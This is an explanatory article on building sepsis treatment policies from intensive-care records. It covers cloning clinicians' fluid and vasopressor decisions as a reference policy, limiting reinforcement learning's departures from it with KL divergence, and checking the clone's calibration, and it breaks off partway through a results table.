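# Cloning clinicians' decisions as a reference policy and keeping reinforcement learning close to it

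## Why start a treatment policy from what clinicians already do

A treatment policy is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each possible treatment, for every condition a patient may be in. To build one from hospital records, researchers can first train a model to predict what clinicians do. They then improve the model with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn sequences of decisions from their eventual results, while keeping it close to the original. Sepsis is the usual test case. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) says this is because its treatment is sequential, its outcomes are grave and large collections of records are available.

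### Dosing in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response to infection. According to *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), it remains the leading cause of death in critical care. Besides treating the infection, intensive-care doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Low blood pressure deprives the tissues of oxygen, but excess fluid can collect in them and damage the organs further. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, says the traditional approach is to give fluids until they bring no further improvement, then vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Partly because the right balance between the two is still disputed, similar patients have received different doses, which a learning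 algorithm can compare.

The records usually come from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the paper that set out the two-step procedure for sepsis, drew 17,898 patients from it, of whom 2,315 died. They cut the days around the onset of sepsis into four-hour windows. In each window a policy has to pick one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible treatments. Level 0 means none of the drug, and each of the other levels covers a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the same kind of grid for a system they named the AI Clinician,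 with these ranges:

| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as noradrenaline) | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 4 | over 0.45 | over 530 |

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state*, $s_t$, summarizes the patient at step $t$. In the 2018 two-step paper, it is a list of 198 numbers (vital signs, laboratory results, age and so on) covering the current window and the three before it. The *action*, $a_t$, is one of the 25 dose combinations. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctors in the records also followed some policy, called the clinician policy, $\mu$, though nobody wrote it down. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards.

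A *reward*, $r_t$, is a number that scores what happened at a step. Raghu and colleagues set it at +15 when a patient survived the stay and −15 when the patient died. At intermediate steps, they added small amounts for changes in lactate, a sign that tissue is short of oxygen, and in the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 while lactate holds steady, the reward for that step is 0.25.

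The *return* adds up the rewards of a trajectory and counts later ones slightly less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is usually just under 1. The AI Clinician used $\gamma = 0.99$ and gave a single reward at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death. An 18-step trajectory that ends in survival therefore has a return of $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or about 84. The *value* of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it would produce. Many methods also estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy.

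### Learning without experiments

Reinforcement learning became well known through games such as Go, where a program can try a move, see the result and adjust. Doctors cannot let a program try doses on septic patients in that way. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that nobody wants to experiment with patients' lives without some evidence that the new treatment may beat current practice. Randomised trials of whole treatment sequences exist, but *Smart Imitator*, a study of learning from imperfect clinical decisions, lists cost, complexity and ethical concerns as obstacles. The remaining option is to learn from a fixed set of past patient records, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

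A patient's record shows the result of the treatment they received, but not what would have happened under the 24 others. Doctors also give sicker patients more aggressive treatment, and those patients die more often, so a comparison that ignores how sick patients were can make a helpful drug appear to increase deaths.

### Why rare treatments look too good

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a learner simply picks the treatment with the best estimated result. It has one patient state, four possible vasopressor doses, and records of 100 decisions made in that state.

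| Dose | Times given | Share of decisions | Survivors | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 40 | 80% |
| Low | 30 | 0.30 | 25 | 83% |
| Medium | 18 | 0.18 | 14 | 78% |
| High | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 100% |

The learner picks the high dose because both patients who received it survived. Suppose the dose's true survival rate is 60 percent, far below that of the other doses. Two patients out of two would still survive 36 percent of the time, so more than a third of such sets of records would make the worst dose look like the best. If fifty patients had received it, they would almost never all survive. Underestimates don't cancel out this error, because if one of the two patients dies, the learner passes over the high dose and the underestimate doesn't affect its choice. Choosing the dose with the highest estimated survival therefore favors overestimates, which are largest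 for the doses given to the fewest patients.

The trouble grows when decisions follow one another. A common method, Q-learning, adjusts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum runs over all 25 actions, including any that no doctor ever took in a state like $s'$. For those a neural network still produces a number, by extrapolation. If the number is too high, it enters the target for $s$, then the target for the state before $s$, and so on back through the stay. A game-playing program would soon try the overrated move and find out. An offline learner gathers no new data, so, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains, the error persists. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) accordingly makes it a requirement of the offline setting that the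 learner assign no value to actions absent from the data.

Gottesman and colleagues saw the effect in policies they trained on real records from MIMIC-III. These policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. No comparable patients had gone untreated, so the data contained no evidence that withholding treatment was worse.

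### Two early policies

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, trained a deep neural network to estimate $Q$ for all 25 actions and took the highest-scoring action in each state. Because Q-learning overestimates $Q$, they used a standard remedy in which one network picks the best next action and a second one scores it. This reduces the bias from taking a maximum, but both networks learn from the same patients, so neither has results for doses that nobody gave. They estimated that the policy could cut hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of 13.7 percent.

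In a follow-up later that year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) grouped the recommendations by severity of illness. Like the doctors, the learned policy used vasopressors sparingly for most patients, but it differed from them when SOFA scores exceeded 15. Raghu and colleagues attributed the difference to the scarcity of data on such patients and advised against relying on the model for them.

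For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues represented patients more simply, by grouping their conditions into 750 clusters. They counted how often each treatment led from one cluster to another and computed the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limits the policy to treatments with at least some history. But five is a small sample. If the true survival rate is 80 percent, all five patients will survive about a third of the time.

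They tested the AI policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, with patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of the actual 17 percent. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The higher estimate is hard to believe because, taken literally, it means the AI policy would prevent almost every death. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4 percent, which gives an average return of about 67 before discounting, and discounting would account for the fall to 56.9. With the same discount, a group in which nobody died would have an average return of about 85.

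Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the suggested doses. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality the same way for their own learned policy and found the same pattern. They also found it for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses, and that alone can produce this pattern.

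### Starting from the clinicians

Copying doctors' decisions would avoid the problem of rare treatments but would ignore patients' outcomes. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitates those doctors will do the same, regardless of the effect on patients' hearts. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a tension between imitation, which can only reproduce current practice, and maximisation, which drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

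The two-step procedure draws on both. In their 2018 paper, Raghu and colleagues first fitted a model to the doctors' recorded choices, without using outcomes. This step, *behaviour cloning*, produces the *cloned policy* $\hat\mu$, an estimate of the doctors' unknown policy $\mu$. They then copied $\hat\mu$ into a new policy $\pi$ and improved $\pi$ in small steps. The cloned policy also serves as the *reference policy*, from which departures are measured and limited. The reason they gave for staying close to the clinicians was interpretability.

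"Far" needs a measure, and two are in common use. Reduce the choice to two actions, a vasopressor or none, in one state. Suppose the reference policy gives the drug with probability 0.2 and the improved policy with probability 0.4. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s)-\hat\mu(a \mid s)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2+0.2) = 0.2$$

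It runs from 0 to 1 and has a plain meaning: among 100 such patients, the change of policy need alter the treatment of only 20. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\mu(a \mid s)} = 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} \approx 0.105$$

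The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree exactly.

The measures give different results for rare treatments. If the reference policy gives the drug with probability 0.01 and the improved policy gives it with probability 0.21, total variation is still 0.2, but the KL divergence is 0.46, more than four times its earlier value. It would be infinite if the reference probability were zero. A limit on KL divergence therefore most strongly restricts shifts towards treatments that doctors seldom give, for which the estimates are worst. KL divergence also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping $\pi$ and $\hat\mu$ in this example reduces it to 0.19.

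### Three claims for closeness

Interpretability is one of three benefits that researchers expect from keeping a policy close to clinicians' decisions. They expect a doctor to understand a policy more easily if it mostly does what doctors do and departs from practice in a few places that someone can examine. Raghu and colleagues asserted this in 2018 without testing it on any doctors.

Safety is another reason to start from what clinicians already do, since a recommendation that everyone understands can still harm a patient. Komorowski and colleagues said they limited the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors chose fairly often for safety reasons. The 2018 two-step paper likewise fell back on the clinicians' policy for patients whose condition its model predicted poorly. Both methods are meant to limit the harm from model errors by keeping to familiar treatments.

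Existing records also provide more evidence about a policy that stays close to what clinicians already do. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform, and it relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. The closer the new policy is to practice, the more such patients there are. Gottesman and colleagues recommended policies similar to physicians' largely for this reason. Zhao treats distance from the clinicians as an indicator of how much of a proposed treatment is still untested.

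## Fitting the clinician policy by supervised learning

The first step is to train a model to estimate, from a patient's state, the probability that clinicians will choose each treatment. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the treatments they chose.

### Turning records into examples

Each four-hour window of a stay supplies one example, which pairs a state $s_t$ with the action $a_t$ that clinicians took next. If the state includes a blood pressure measured after a nurse has turned up the vasopressor, the model can infer the dose from its effect. It will then predict past decisions very well but be useless at the bedside, where nobody has chosen the dose yet. Pei and colleagues prevent this by ending the state at one window and taking the action from the next. The last window of each stay has no next action, so the 43,468 windows from their 4,043 training patients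 yield 39,425 examples. Where a measurement is missing, they use the patient's most recent earlier value, or the median of the training patients if there is none.

Recorded doses vary continuously, and researchers sort them into the five levels per drug described earlier. Cutting at the quartiles gives every non-zero level of a drug about the same number of examples, though some of the 25 combinations remain rare. It also makes the levels depend on the data set. The top fluid level starts at 530 mL in the AI Clinician's grid and at about 626 mL in the preprocessed data of Pei and colleagues, so "level 4" may refer to different volumes in different models.

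Before training, researchers set some patients aside to test the model on. They have to split the data by patient rather than by example, because two successive windows from one stay look much alike and often carry the same treatment. A model trained on the first window would have an unfair advantage when tested on the second. Pei and colleagues kept 450 patients for validation, which guides choices made during training, and another 500 for the final test.

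### How much history the state should hold

A mean blood pressure of 65 may call for different responses depending on whether it is rising or falling, so a single window may not contain everything the clinician considered. This is a reason to include four windows, or sixteen hours of data, in each state, as Raghu and colleagues did with their 198-number states.

Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, tested how much a patient's history adds to a clinician model. They fitted models to the records of 20,932 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 possible actions, and varied the information each model received. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a case in which clinicians gave a certain treatment above a case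 in which they did not. Random guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect ranking scores 100 percent.

| Information in the state | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 82.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Previous doses | 88.0 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Current measurements and previous doses | 91.3 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| The same, plus totals over the stay | 91.9 | 92.3 | 95.3 |
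| The same, plus two earlier windows | 92.3 | 92.6 | 95.5 |

The last dose alone predicts the next dose better than all the current measurements do. With both the last dose and the measurements, the neural network scores 94.7, and adding all older information raises the score by less than one point. A recurrent network, which processes the whole stay window by window and keeps a running memory, scores 95.7.

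The averages understate how much the state matters for some patients. Matsson and colleagues grouped patients by how fast an early-warning score was changing, then compared logistic regression on the previous doses alone with a model that used the full history. The logistic regression's AUROC was about 7 percent lower in two groups whose scores were fairly stable, and 9 to 11 percent lower in the groups that were improving or worsening fastest. Previous doses were also poor predictors early in the stay, when clinicians are still settling on a treatment.

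A fuller history can also help when researchers use the clone to evaluate a new policy. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that a history-based model can reduce the evaluation's error in large samples, even if the true policy ignores history.

Some of what clinicians know appears only in their notes, where much of the text is copied from earlier notes. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ventilator settings in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*. One of their methods separated repeated sentences from new ones, encoded the two groups separately and added both encodings to the state. Policies trained on these states had higher estimated values than policies trained on raw notes or no notes. The study compared final policies, so this result doesn't show whether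 notes make the clone itself more accurate.

### The loss and what it minimises

In the example with four vasopressor doses, suppose that the fitted model gives a probability of 0.60 to no vasopressor, 0.30 to a low dose, 0.08 to a medium dose and 0.02 to a high dose. These four probabilities are the cloned policy $\hat\mu$ in this state. They do not match the records exactly because the model uses the same weights for thousands of states, and a change that improves the fit in one state can worsen it in another.

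For each recorded decision, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action taken.

| Dose | Share of recorded decisions | Cloned probability | Loss if clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 25 combinations of the full grid would have a loss of $\ln 25$, or 3.22, on every decision. The loss on the high dose is larger because the model gave that dose a probability below 1/25. If the model had given the dose a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

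The cross-entropy is the average loss over all $N$ examples, where $\varphi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights:

$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \hat\mu_\varphi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For the 100 decisions in the example it comes to about 1.15.

Minimising this average is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the weights under which the observed data are most probable. The probability that the model gives to all the recorded actions together, taking each state as given, is the product

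$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \hat\mu_\varphi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

and the logarithm of this product is $-N L(\varphi)$. Whatever makes $L$ smallest therefore makes the product largest. The probability of a whole trajectory contains further factors for how the patient's condition changed after each treatment, but $\varphi$ does not appear in them. That is why researchers can fit the clone without any model of the disease.

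The connection with KL divergence appears when the average runs over what clinicians would do in state $s$, and not over a finite sample. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$-\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\ln \hat\mu_\varphi(a \mid s) = -\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\ln \mu(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \hat\mu_\varphi)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the clinicians' policy. It measures how much their treatment of such patients varies, and it does not depend on $\varphi$. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the clinicians' distribution to the model's. If we use the recorded shares as $\mu$, the entropy in the example is 1.095 and the divergence is 0.055. Even a perfect clone would have a loss of 1.095 here, so a high loss may be due to disagreement among clinicians rather than a poor model.

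Weisenthal also equates imitation with maximum likelihood and with minimising KL divergence, but writes the imitator's policy first. The derivation puts the clinicians' policy first. With that order, ruling out something clinicians do increases the divergence sharply, but leaving a 1 percent probability on a dose that nobody gives adds only about 0.01. A clone can therefore keep small probabilities on treatments that never appear in the records.

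The loss also ignores the order of the doses. If clinicians give the medium dose, the loss is 2.53 whether the model gave the most probability to a low dose, which is one level away, or to no dose. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which presents a data set on insulin dosing in intensive care, adds an ordinal loss to the cross-entropy to account for that order.

### Training the network without memorising patients

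Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. A network normally produces a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Each example pushes the chosen action's score up by one minus that action's probability, and pushes every other action's score down by that action's probability. If clinicians gave the high dose in the example, its score gets an upward push of 0.98, and the other three get downward pushes of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. If they gave none, the upward push is only 0.40. Over many decisions, the pushes cancel when the model's probability for each action equals the share of decisions in which clinicians chose it.

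If training runs too long, the network starts to memorise individual patients. Its loss on the training patients keeps falling, while its loss on the validation patients begins to rise. Early stopping ends training around that point. Matsson and colleagues stopped training their sepsis networks after 25 passes through the data without improvement.

Raghu and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units for the clone in their two-step procedure. With 198 inputs and 25 outputs, such a network has about 18,500 weights, slightly more than the number of patients in the study. To prevent overfitting, they added an L2 penalty, which charges for the squares of the weights:

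$$L(\varphi) + \lambda \sum_j \varphi_j^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Large weights let a tiny difference between two patients produce a large difference in the prediction, and a network needs that to memorise individuals.

This penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero gives each of the 25 treatments a probability of 0.04. If researchers kept the penalty in the second stage, it would draw the policy towards random dosing, not towards the clone. Researchers also use the word "regularisation" for keeping the later policy near the clinicians, but Raghu and colleagues relied on the copied weights and small steps of the second stage to do that.

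### Kinds of model

Any method that produces probabilities can model the clinicians, but a neural network suits the second step because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by adjusting its weights, and a neural network has weights to copy and adjust. A nearest-neighbour model lacks such weights because it simply finds the past states most similar to the present one and calculates what share of them received each treatment.

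Raghu and colleagues started the improved policy from a neural network's estimate of the clinicians' policy, but evaluated it using clinicians' probabilities estimated by a nearest-neighbour model with 250 neighbours. They based the second choice on *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018), which compared four kinds of model on sepsis states built in the same way. The nearest-neighbour probabilities were closer to the share of similar patients who received each treatment than the probabilities from a neural network, logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. However, someone has to define "similar", and with 250 equally weighted neighbours the model can't assign a probability between 0 and 0.004.

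A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, then estimates a patient's probability of receiving each treatment as the share of their group that received it. A doctor can follow the few questions that apply to one patient, but the whole tree is harder to understand. For rheumatoid arthritis, Matsson and colleagues needed around 30 groups to get close to the best performance in predicting treatment changes.

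Prototype models compare the patient with a set of real patient histories selected during training, so a doctor can look at the cases behind a prediction. In the sepsis comparison, a prototype model reached an AUROC of 94.9, close to the recurrent network's 95.7. A recurrent decision tree, which carries information forward through the stay, reached only 77.0. How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, if any, therefore depends on the type of model.

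In *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024), a recurrent network takes in the patient's history and produces the coefficients of a small linear model, which predicts the decision from the current measurements. For antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, this method had an AUROC of 82 percent, against 83 to 84 for recurrent networks alone and 57 for ordinary logistic regression. A doctor can see how much each current measurement counted, but not why the network produced those coefficients. Some of the gain over logistic regression may come simply from using the patient's history. When Matsson and colleagues gave logistic regression a summary of past visits, its AUROC for predicting brain scans in suspected Alzheimer's disease rose from 56 to 65 percent.

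### Dose probabilities from a language model

A language model normally answers in free text. A sentence recommending a dose is one sample from the model and does not show the probability the model gave to that dose or to the 24 other combinations. The second step needs those probabilities to measure departures from the model's policy.

Pei and colleagues solved this for Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They presented each patient state as labelled fields, such as a heart rate of 74 marked "normal", and trained the model to answer with two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor level and one for the fluid level. The training loss was again cross-entropy, summed over the tokens in the answer.

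To obtain the probabilities, they do not let the model write freely. At the position of the vasopressor digit, they discard every continuation except the five valid digits and rescale those to sum to 1. They then insert each of the five digits in turn and do the same for the fluid digit that follows. This yields one distribution over vasopressor levels and five over fluid levels. The probability of a combination is a product:

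$$\hat\mu(v, f \mid s) = \hat\mu(v \mid s)\,\hat\mu(f \mid s, v)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to vasopressor level 0 and, given that level, a probability of 0.4 to fluid level 2, the pair has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The probabilities of all 25 pairs sum to 1, and no answer can be malformed.

These probabilities are exactly the ones the system uses, but they may differ from the clinicians' probabilities. Pei and colleagues also divide the scores by a "temperature" of 0.7 before rescaling, which makes likely choices even more likely. In the four-dose example, this would raise the probability of no vasopressor from 0.60 to 0.70 and lower that of the high dose from 0.02 to about 0.005.

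As a control, they trained a small numerical network on the same 20 measurements, using validation cross-entropy to decide when to stop. Before any training on outcomes, one off-policy evaluation method gave the two clones the same estimated value. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the language model makes better decisions, and the argument for using it is that clinicians can read its inputs and outputs.

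### Common treatments and repeated treatments

Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the model's first choice matches the clinicians' choice, and it can make any of these models look better than it is. In the four-dose example, the clone's first choice is no vasopressor, which is right 50 times out of 100. A rule that always picks no vasopressor is equally accurate. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that clinicians mostly chose low-intensity treatments at every level of severity. A model could therefore score well without using any information about how sick patients are.

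One remedy is to give rare treatments more weight in the loss. *ALPACA* (2026), which models medication for Alzheimer's disease, does this in a clinician model covering 17 classes of drug. It multiplies the loss on visits where patients received a drug by the ratio of visits without the drug to visits with it, raised to the power 0.55. For a drug given at 2 percent of visits, the multiplier is about 8.5. The model then misses fewer rare prescriptions, but its probabilities no longer match how often clinicians prescribe each drug. In the same example, the weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of about 15 percent. This may be acceptable in a baseline for comparison, which is how *ALPACA* uses the model, but it would make rare treatments seem normal in a reference policy.

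Repetition is a bigger problem, because clinicians often continue whatever they gave before. Suppose they repeat the previous dose combination in 80 percent of windows. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to the previous combination and divides the rest evenly among the other 24 has a cross-entropy of about 1.14, far below the 3.22 of an even guess, without using any measurement of the patient. A clone should therefore have to beat this rule, not just an even guess.

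Scoring each type of decision separately also shows which ones the clone predicts well. For its insulin clone, *Insulin4RL* reports an AUROC of 0.942 for stopping the infusion, 0.912 for decreasing it, 0.897 for increasing it and 0.824 for doing nothing. The clone can recognise changes, but it is weakest at predicting when clinicians will leave the rate alone.

### Predicting a change first

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, built clinicians' tendency to repeat the previous treatment into their model. They wanted a readable model of clinicians' decisions that they could use to build policies from the most common treatments. When they fitted an ordinary decision tree to arthritis records, it split patients mainly by their previous treatment and then repeated many of the same splits in each branch.

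Their design uses two trees. The first estimates the probability $p_{\text{switch}}$ that the treatment will change. The second learns only from the occasions when it did change and estimates which treatment comes next. Since a patient who switches cannot stay on the old treatment, the model deletes that option from the second tree's output and rescales the others to sum to 1, which gives $\tilde p(k \mid s)$ for each treatment $k$. The two parts then combine:

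$$\hat\mu(k \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - p_{\text{switch}}(s) & \text{if } k \text{ is the previous treatment} \\ p_{\text{switch}}(s)\,\tilde p(k \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the patient in the four-dose example has had no vasopressor so far, and the first tree gives a 0.40 probability of change. The second tree gives 0.20 to none, 0.60 to low, 0.16 to medium and 0.04 to high. Staying at "none" would not be a change, so we remove it and rescale the others to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.60 goes to no vasopressor. These are the cloned probabilities used above, but a doctor can now see separate judgements about whether to start the drug and how much to give.

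A further version adds a third tree for the first decision of each patient, when there is nothing to repeat. The results, as AUROC percentages averaged over 50 random divisions of the patients, differ between the two diseases:

| Model | Rheumatoid arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 92.0 | 86.9 |
| Two trees | 92.8 | 86.0 |
| Two trees and a first-decision tree | 94.9 | 86.8 |
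| Recurrent network | 91.8 | 88.1 |

In arthritis, the three-tree version beat even the recurrent network. Most of the gain came from the third tree, probably because most patients start with the same class of drug. In sepsis, the extra structure brought no improvement. Matsson and colleagues explain that arthritis patients see their doctor every few months and either stay on a drug or change it, whereas intensive-care staff give fluids and vasopressors continuously, so the decision does not divide as naturally into two parts.

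The sepsis scores are also several points lower than those in the 2024 comparison. The patients and variables differed somewhat, and the 2025 study covered the first 24 hours, while the earlier one covered up to 72. If clinicians mostly repeat their earlier decisions later in the stay, a longer period adds easy predictions, which would raise the average without any improvement in the model.

A clone that relies heavily on the previous dose also makes it harder to keep the policy close to clinicians' decisions in the second step. Suppose the improved policy moves a patient from no vasopressor to a low dose. In the next window, the previous dose is "low", so the clone gives a high probability to continuing it. Limiting the policy's distance from the clone in each window would then do little to return the patient to no vasopressor. The policy could reach the high dose through a few moderate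 departures, and the clone would then favour continuing that dose.

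## Checking the cloned policy before relying on it

Later steps use the cloned policy's probabilities, not just the treatment it rates most likely. The penalty for departing from clinicians is based on the difference between the improved policy's probabilities and the clone's. A rule against unusual treatments excludes any treatment whose probability under the clone is below a threshold. Off-policy evaluation multiplies each recorded result by an *importance weight*, which is the improved policy's probability for the recorded treatment divided by the clone's.

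In the four-dose example, the clone gives the high dose a probability of 0.02, which matches the records. Suppose a second clone gives it 0.005 and adds the remaining 0.015 to the medium dose. If the improved policy gives the high dose with probability 0.10, a patient who received that dose has an importance weight of 5 under the original clone and 20 under the second. The dose's contribution to the KL divergence rises from 0.16 to 0.30, and a threshold of 0.01 would now rule out the dose.

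The usual scores do not reveal this problem. Both clones rank "no vasopressor" as the most likely choice, so both are right 50% of the time. The new clone even has a slightly lower cross-entropy (1.146 instead of 1.149) because its probability for the medium dose is closer to the records, and clinicians gave that dose nine times as often as the high one.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. Clinicians should have chosen a treatment in 20 percent of the windows where the model gives it a probability of 0.2. Training on cross-entropy encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019).

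The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's first choices into bins according to their probability. In each bin $b$, it compares the share of first choices that were right, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$, with their average probability, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $N$ the total number. The four-dose example has only one bin. The first choice has a probability of 0.60 and is right half the time, so the ECE is 0.10 for both clones. The calculation does not use the probabilities of the other three doses.

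Static calibration error (SCE), which Nixon and colleagues introduced to fill this gap, makes the same comparison for each of the $K$ treatments and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b} \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b,k)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

The original clone is off by 0.10 for no vasopressor and by 0.10 for the medium dose, which gives an SCE of 0.05. The new clone is off by 0.10 for no vasopressor, 0.085 for the medium dose and 0.015 for the high dose, which also gives an SCE of 0.05. Both measures use differences, so an error of 0.015 has little effect on them even when it changes a ratio fourfold.

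Counting rare treatments would catch the error. Over 2,000 decisions in states like this one, the new clone predicts 10 high doses, while clinicians who give the dose 2 percent of the time would give about 40. Very small probabilities need a separate check in a reference policy because they produce the largest importance weights. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving such probabilities, for example those under 0.01, out of the calibration score because they can dominate it when there are many classes, which may suit an image classifier.

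A clone can be well calibrated without being able to tell patients apart. For example, a model that ignored the patient and always predicted each treatment with a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore need to check cross-entropy or AUROC as well as calibration.

If a clone is overconfident, researchers can correct its probabilities without retraining it. *Temperature scaling* divides all the clone's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on validation patients. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them, as Pei and colleagues' 0.7 did. In the example, a temperature of 1.2 would lower the probability of no vasopressor from 0.60 to 0.55 and raise that of the medium dose from 0.08 to 0.10, bringing both closer to the records. But it would also raise the probability of the high dose, which was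 already right, from 0.02 to 0.03. A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between treatments.

The choice of measure also affects how successful a correction looks. Nixon and colleagues applied a correction to a model that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand kinds of object. The ECE fell by 78 percent, but the calibration error measured class by class fell by only 19 percent.

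### The 2018 calibration study

In 2018, Raghu and colleagues tested how much errors in a clinician model distort the estimated value of a new policy. They began with an artificial problem because they knew its true action probabilities. An agent starts in the top left corner of a map and makes 15 moves, each a step in one of four directions or a pause, with some random drift. It earns a reward near the top right corner and a penalty near the bottom left. The researchers estimated the agent's policy with nearest-neighbour models and varied their accuracy by changing the number of neighbours and the amount of training data. An average error of only 0.06 in the probability of the chosen action could shift the estimated value by over 50 percent.

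Small errors can have such large effects because the weights multiply from step to step. If the true probability of each chosen action is 0.50 and the model gives 0.44, the weight is 1.14 times too large after one step and 6.8 times too large after fifteen. Some methods divide by the sum of the weights, which cancels any error that all trajectories share, but errors usually differ between trajectories.

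For sepsis, nobody knows the true probabilities. Raghu and colleagues estimated them for each of 500 test states by finding the 150 most similar states in the test set and counting how often those patients received each of the 25 treatments. They measured similarity across all 198 numbers in the state, with double weight on nine of them, including the SOFA score, lactate and blood pressure. The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's probabilities and these estimates.

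| Model | SOFA 0–4 | SOFA 5–9 | SOFA 10–13 | SOFA 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
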